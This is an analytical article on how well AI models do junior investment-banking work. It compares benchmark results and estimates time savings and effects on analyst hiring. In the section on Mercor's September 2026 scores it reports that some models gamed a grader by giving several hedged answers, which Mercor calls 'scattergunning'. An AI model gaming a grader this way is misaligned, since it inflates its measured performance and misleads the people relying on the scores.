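This seems right about financial models but much less so about formatting. An analyst who has spent an evening finding out why a balance sheet doesn't balance will probably spot the same mistake in an AI's workbook. Putting percentages in italics teaches very little. If Srinivasan's forecast is right, the problem will get worse, because reviewers need to know what a good model looks like, and most of them learned that by building models.

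DuBravac compares AI to Excel, which streamlined some work without eliminating it, and would answer that analysts will start on complex models sooner. That could happen, but banks currently train juniors through work they need done anyway. If AI does that work, a bank that wants its juniors to build models has to pay for the practice separately, and a competitor can then hire them away. Some banks would presumably still pay, since they will eventually need senior bankers.

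### Test scores from December 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI has an internal test of spreadsheet tasks that a junior banker might do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), examples include a three-statement model of a Fortune 500 company, with proper formatting and citations, and an LBO model for taking a listed company private. The company published these average scores between December 2025 and April 2026:

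| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.5% |

Mercor's results for January 2026 were far lower. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software and work through a task in many steps. Teams of professionals first acted out 33 projects over five to ten days each, creating the emails, spreadsheets and slides that such projects produce. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete only by using those files. A third of the tasks were in investment banking, and the rest in law and consulting.

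An agent passed a task only if it met every criterion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, passing 24.0% of tasks on the first try. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied for the lead in banking at 27.3%. Inconsistency was a big part of the problem. Across all three fields, GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight tries, but only 11.0% all eight times.

Most of these banking tasks were fairly small. Experts estimated that they took 1.36 hours on average, and only 27 of the 160 required the agent to produce or edit a file. One sample task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from its annual accounts. Lau and colleagues showed tests of this kind to bankers, who objected that some tasks were artificial and that the rubrics could reward unusable work. Lau and colleagues work for Handshake, Mercor's competitor, but the complaint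 seems reasonable. Vidgen and colleagues had already defended such tasks in January, fairly pointing out that an agent has to get many intermediate steps right to reach a single correct number. Their test checks well whether the number is right, but a colleague also has to be able to use the workbook behind it.

BankerToolBench comes closer to checking that. Lau and colleagues tested nine AI models for their April 2026 paper. GPT-5.4, which scored 87.3% on OpenAI's own test, did best but still failed nearly half of the rubric criteria. Bankers reviewed AI-made files and judged none of them ready to send to a superior unchanged. Lau and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.4's work would need light edits at most 16% of the time. The model passed every critical criterion on 2% of tasks.

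The gap between 87% and roughly half is probably due mainly to the tasks. BankerToolBench often requires several files that agree with one another, and the AI has to find much of the data itself. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting. Lau and colleagues found that even work scoring above 95 on their rubrics could be unfit for a client, so an average score in the high 80s doesn't mean a bank can use 87% of the workbooks.

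### Did Project Mercury cause the improvement?

The closest thing to a public link between Project Mercury and GPT-5.4 is a sentence in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), which says the company "worked closely with industry practitioners" to improve the model on finance work, including financial modeling. That phrase could describe Project Mercury's contractors, but also staff at a bank that was already an OpenAI customer. The announcement mentions neither Project Mercury nor Mercor.

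The timing also fits, since former bankers were building workbooks for OpenAI in October 2025 and the score rose 28 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4.

But OpenAI's models were also improving at other office work. In GDPval, experts compare AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. GPT-5 matched or beat the professional 38.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 83.0% of the time. This 44-point gain is the same as the one on the banking test over the same period. The two scales measure different things, so the match is partly a coincidence, but the gain in banking doesn't seem to need a separate explanation.

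On a third test, FinanceAgent, which consists of financial research questions, GPT-5.2 scored 59.5%, GPT-5.4 scored 56.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 60.0%. So OpenAI's models got much better at making spreadsheets but hardly improved at answering questions about finance. OpenAI says it put particular effort into spreadsheets, presentations and documents for GPT-5.4. Workbooks from former bankers would have been useful for that, but so would spreadsheets from accountants or engineers. Project Mercury plausibly contributed, but these announcements don't show how much.

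### Mercor's scores in September 2026

In early July, Mercor discovered that some models were giving several answers to tasks that had only one. This raised their scores because the grader checked whether the right answer was present. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning" and point out that a banker wouldn't normally hand in an LBO model with one case using the mean and another using the median.

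Mercor's revised test of September 8 has 80 tasks in each field and gives no credit for hedged answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads, passing 68.6% of tasks on the first try. Part of the increase from January's 24.0% came from Mercor making the tasks clearer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, passing 56.3% of tasks on all four tries.

Those figures cover all three fields. For banking alone, Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026) ranks Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash first. It passed 71.3% of 160 tasks on the first try. Mercor's leaderboard *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* has Claude Fable 5.1 first in banking with only 55.7%, although it ranks AIs by the average share of criteria they meet, which gives partial credit and so should produce higher scores. By that same measure, *Best AI models* gives Claude Fable 5.1 66.7% in banking. The software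 through which the AI worked may explain the difference. AI has clearly become much better at these tasks since January, but it is hard to put one number on the improvement.

GPT-6 Astra led that second leaderboard in law and consulting, while versions of Claude Fable took the top three places in banking. If Project Mercury gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, that advantage had disappeared by then or didn't carry over to Mercor's tasks. This isn't very surprising, since competitors were also hiring bankers.

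One of Mercor's sample tasks helps show why agents still fail. The agent receives a finished merger model and has to change two assumptions, then work out how the deal would affect each company's shareholders. It must do this for every combination of two bid premiums and two levels of cash payment, which makes eight numbers, and it fails the task if any of them is wrong. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each number right, and the errors were independent, it would get all eight right only 66% of the time. In practice the errors would tend to occur together, since all eight numbers depend on the same model.

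Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It writes that experienced bankers are still needed to turn AI's analysis into work that is ready for a deal, and it offers to supply them. It also licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that existing tests barely cover. Mercor makes tests, so it benefits from this finding, though it calls the estimate provisional and says its list of 29 benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is.

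Mercor has a product to sell, which is a better reason to doubt its commentary than its scores, since outsiders can check the scores by downloading the tasks and running them. For example, Mercor claims that agents can't yet reliably build a complex financial model from scratch, but its sample task only requires editing an existing one, so the task is weak evidence for the claim. OpenAI's internal test does involve building financial models, and GPT-5.5 scored 88.5% on it, but OpenAI also has a product to sell.

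### OpenAI's own banker and its product for banks

In July 2026 OpenAI advertised for a "subject matter expert" in investment banking, a staff position on its Applied AI team in San Francisco. The job included finding valuable uses for AI in finance, according to *OpenAI is looking for a 'Subject Matter Expert in Investment Banking'* (Hale, 2026). The Next Web adds that the person would "define the quality bar" for AI-assisted banking work. They would also identify which tasks AI should automate, which decisions it should only assist with, and what should stay under human review.

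This job is broader than that of a Project Mercury contractor, who builds one financial model a week to show OpenAI what a good workbook looks like. The new employee would decide what counts as good work across research, valuation and client materials, and would need to know how the work changes between analyst and director. If OpenAI had thought it could already automate all of a junior banker's job, it would have had less need for someone to make these judgments.

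ChatGPT for Financial Services followed on September 10. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that makes Excel workbooks and PowerPoint slides in a bank's own templates and cites the data it uses. OpenAI showed reporters a few sample slides that GPT-6 Astra had made in about ten minutes. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that looking good in a demo is different from being usable, and that OpenAI relies on experts to tell the difference.

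Those experts now include current bankers. Morgan Stanley and Evercore helped choose the product's features, and OpenAI says its work with partners will inform post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to do particular tasks well. Former employees of both firms were among the contractors in Bloomberg's report. So by 2026 banks were directly giving OpenAI some of the guidance it had earlier bought from former bankers. The banks aren't necessarily giving it their files, since OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

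### How much time could AI save?

The year covered by DuBravac's forecast ended in October 2026. By then, Morgan Stanley and Evercore were clearly trying to automate some of this work, so his forecast that firms would try looks right for those two, but his figure of 60% to 70% is harder to judge.

As a rough illustration, suppose an analyst needs five hours to build a financial model and one hour to check an AI's version. The analyst uses the AI's version if it passes the check and otherwise builds the model from scratch. The average time per model is then 1 + 5 × (1 − p) hours, where p is the share of AI versions that pass.

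| AI versions that pass | Hours per model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5.2 | −4% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 30% |
| 70% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 70% |

With GPT-5.4's 16% pass rate on BankerToolBench, using AI this way would have wasted a little time. Saving 60% to 70% of the time would require a pass rate of 80% to 90%. The best banking score on Mercor's test would be enough to save about half the time, but Mercor's tasks are much shorter and simpler than building a model that takes five hours.

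The real saving could be larger, because a flawed workbook usually has parts worth keeping. It could also be smaller, because an hour may not be enough to check a complicated financial model, and analysts under time pressure will miss some errors. Better AI models help both by being right more often and by leaving the analyst less to fix.

Office workers' estimates are lower. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that the average user of ChatGPT's version for large companies reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, and that heavy users reported saving more than ten hours a week. Ten hours is about a third of the saving that DuBravac's forecast implies for an analyst with 50 hours of lower-level tasks. These users had all kinds of jobs and used older models, so bankers in late 2026 may be saving considerably more.

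### Tasks and jobs

None of this establishes that banks have cut junior jobs. Neither Forlini nor OpenAI says how many hours analysts saved or how many analysts a bank decided not to hire. The Next Web reports that JPMorgan spends $18 billion a year on technology and Goldman Sachs $6 billion, but these figures don't help much because they are totals for the whole bank.

The number of new analysts that banks hire each year would be a more useful measure, though it reacts slowly. Large American banks typically fill much of each class from summer interns recruited a year or more ahead, so they made many of their decisions about the 2026 class before Project Mercury became public and before AI could do much of the work. Hiring also rises and falls with the number of deals. A bank could hire more analysts in a busy year and still need fewer per deal because of AI, so the ratio of analysts to deals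 would be more informative than either number alone.

InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) cites a survey of senior leaders in financial advice, a neighboring industry. About three-quarters expected AI-driven restructuring to affect junior roles most, nearly twice the share who expected this for mid-level or senior roles. However, financial advisers mostly serve individuals and families, and leaders' expectations are a poor substitute for payroll data.

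### Teaching a possible replacement

Foody has been fairly open about Mercor's aim. He told The New York Times, in a remark quoted by InvestmentNews, that capturing the output of whole firms was "the bottleneck to a frontier lab automating everything that people do". Professionals who take this work are helping to remove that bottleneck. InvestmentNews describes a Mercor listing that offers financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour.

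Danielle Li, a management professor at MIT, has argued in the Financial Times that once a worker's expertise is in an AI model, it effectively stops belonging to the worker, who usually receives nothing extra for it. She cites research on call centers, where AI helped newer agents most because it passed on the techniques of the best ones. She warns that, in the extreme case, skilled workers train a system that lets their employer replace them with cheaper, less experienced people.

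If Li's account holds in banking, AI could let an analyst do the job of an associate, who costs more to employ. That would be surprising, because the usual fear is that AI will replace analysts.

Project Mercury's contractors are partly an exception to her argument, because OpenAI's suppliers did pay them for their expertise, and most had already left banking. The people with the most to lose are probably students who hope to become analysts in a few years, and they get none of the $150 an hour. The MBA candidates in Bloomberg's report fall between these two groups. Banks normally hire MBA graduates as associates, whose work includes checking what analysts produce, so the AI they helped train may later assist them or replace them.
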